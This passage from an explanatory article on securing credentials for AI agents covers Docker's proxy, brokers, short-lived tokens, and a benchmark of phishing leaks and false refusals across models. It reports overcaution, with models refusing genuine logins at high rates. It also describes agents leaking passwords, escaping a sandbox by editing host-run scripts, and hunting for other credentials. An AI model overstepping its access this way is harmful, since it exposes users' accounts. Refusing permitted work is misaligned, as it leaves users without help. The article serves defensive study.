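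Helper scripts carry a similar risk. Docker's proxy can get a credential by running a command on the host, and by default it reruns the command after 55 minutes. If the command is a script in the shared project folder, the agent could edit it, and the host would later run the agent's version outside the sandbox. Docker tells users to keep such scripts, and anything they load, outside folders the sandbox can change.

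### When a short-lived token is enough

A broker is another service that someone has to install, update and monitor. If several agents depend on the same broker, they all lose access when it fails, and an intruder who breaks into it may obtain every credential it holds. Giving each agent its own proxy, as in *Caging the Agents*, limits an outage to one agent but puts the keys in more places.

Proxies also break some tools. Anthropic's GitHub proxy blocks GraphQL, one of GitHub's programming interfaces, so `gh pr` and `gh issue` don't work in cloud sessions. The JavaScript tool Bun has known problems downloading packages through Anthropic's general network proxy.

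Anthropic says that not every deployment needs maximum security, and that a developer on a laptop has different requirements from a company processing many customers' data. If an agent has to read one private repository this afternoon, a read-only token for that repository that expires tonight is a reasonable choice. The agent may print the token, but a thief could use it only to read that repository, and only until tonight, even if nobody notices the exposure.

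Giving the agent a short-lived token with narrow permissions works only if the agent can't obtain more tokens by itself. The expiry date gives little protection if the agent can read a refresh token or run `gh auth token`, which prints the developer's own GitHub token. The developer should create the token outside the agent's environment and pass in only that token. The issuer also has to offer narrow permissions and short lifetimes, which many API keys don't have.

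The token's lifetime should cover the whole task. If it expires halfway through, the agent receives an authentication error and may start searching the machine for another credential. A program that the agent cannot access can renew the token during longer jobs.

A short credential lifetime is a poor safeguard for actions that take seconds and are hard to undo, such as sending money or publishing software. For these actions, an action broker is worth the extra work because it can limit the amount of money sent or wait for a person's approval.

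### Relying on the model's judgement

An agent that holds a real credential has to decide where it can safely send it. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models make this decision. The agents handled email and web pages rather than code, but a coding agent faces the same choice when a web page or an error message prompts it to log in.

The researchers invented 15 services, including banks and health providers, and gave the agents made-up passwords and personal data for them. The agents could open pages, submit forms and, in some tests, reply to emails. In the "directed" setting, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in. In the "autonomous" setting, the user asked it to sort an inbox and didn't mention logging in. Half of the cases involved phishing, with signs such as a misspelled domain or an unencrypted connection, and each phishing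 case had a genuine counterpart.

The leak rate is the share of phishing cases in which the agent submitted any of the private data. The false-refusal rate is the share of genuine cases in which it submitted no form.

| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Autonomous: leaks | Autonomous: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
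| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7% | about 13% | about 41% | about 45% |

Every model leaked data in both settings. Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8% when the task changed, without any added defence. The model also acted much less often on genuine messages, so the average of its success rates on phishing and genuine cases fell from 81.1% to 54.9%. An agent that never submitted anything would score 50%.

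Some of the results counted as false refusals could be sensible. The user had asked the agent to sort the inbox, so it could reasonably leave a genuine login request for the user to handle. Still, the high false refusal rates show that an agent may leak few credentials because it does not act on requests rather than because it recognises phishing.

Asking for more caution had a similar effect. When the user told GPT-5-mini to check the site first, its directed leak rate fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but its false refusal rate rose from zero to 46.9%. General advice to act safely didn't help Opus 4.8, which leaked in 53.6% of directed cases with the advice and 46.9% without it.

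Specific information worked better. When Ahmed and colleagues gave the models the official domains and told them to compare these with the page's address, Opus 4.8's directed leak rate fell from 46.9% to 12.0%, and its false refusal rate from 18.8% to zero. Most of the other models also improved on both measures.

Many of the remaining leaks happened because the agents checked the domain but ignored the missing encryption. In directed cases where the domain was correct but the connection was unencrypted, Opus 4.8 submitted data 90.6% of the time. This sends the password to the right company but lets others on the network read it. Without those cases, Opus 4.8's directed leak rate would be about 23% and Sonnet 5's about 10%.

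Agents that avoided a phishing page did not always complete the user's task. In a third set of tests, the user had a real task and the agent could find the correct site elsewhere in its records. GPT-5-mini did best, logging in safely in 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing but never completed the login.

Stronger models released since then may do better, but checking the domain and the encryption doesn't require a model. Docker's proxy adds a credential only to encrypted requests for approved hosts, so a phishing site would receive at most a placeholder, and genuine requests would still go through. A model can still help notice suspicious requests, but its judgement is a weak basis for giving an agent a key that could empty an account.

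Docker's method doesn't cover the web forms in these tests, because its proxy replaces placeholders in request headers but not in request bodies. To protect a password entered in a form, a broker must submit the login itself, and only to the correct site.
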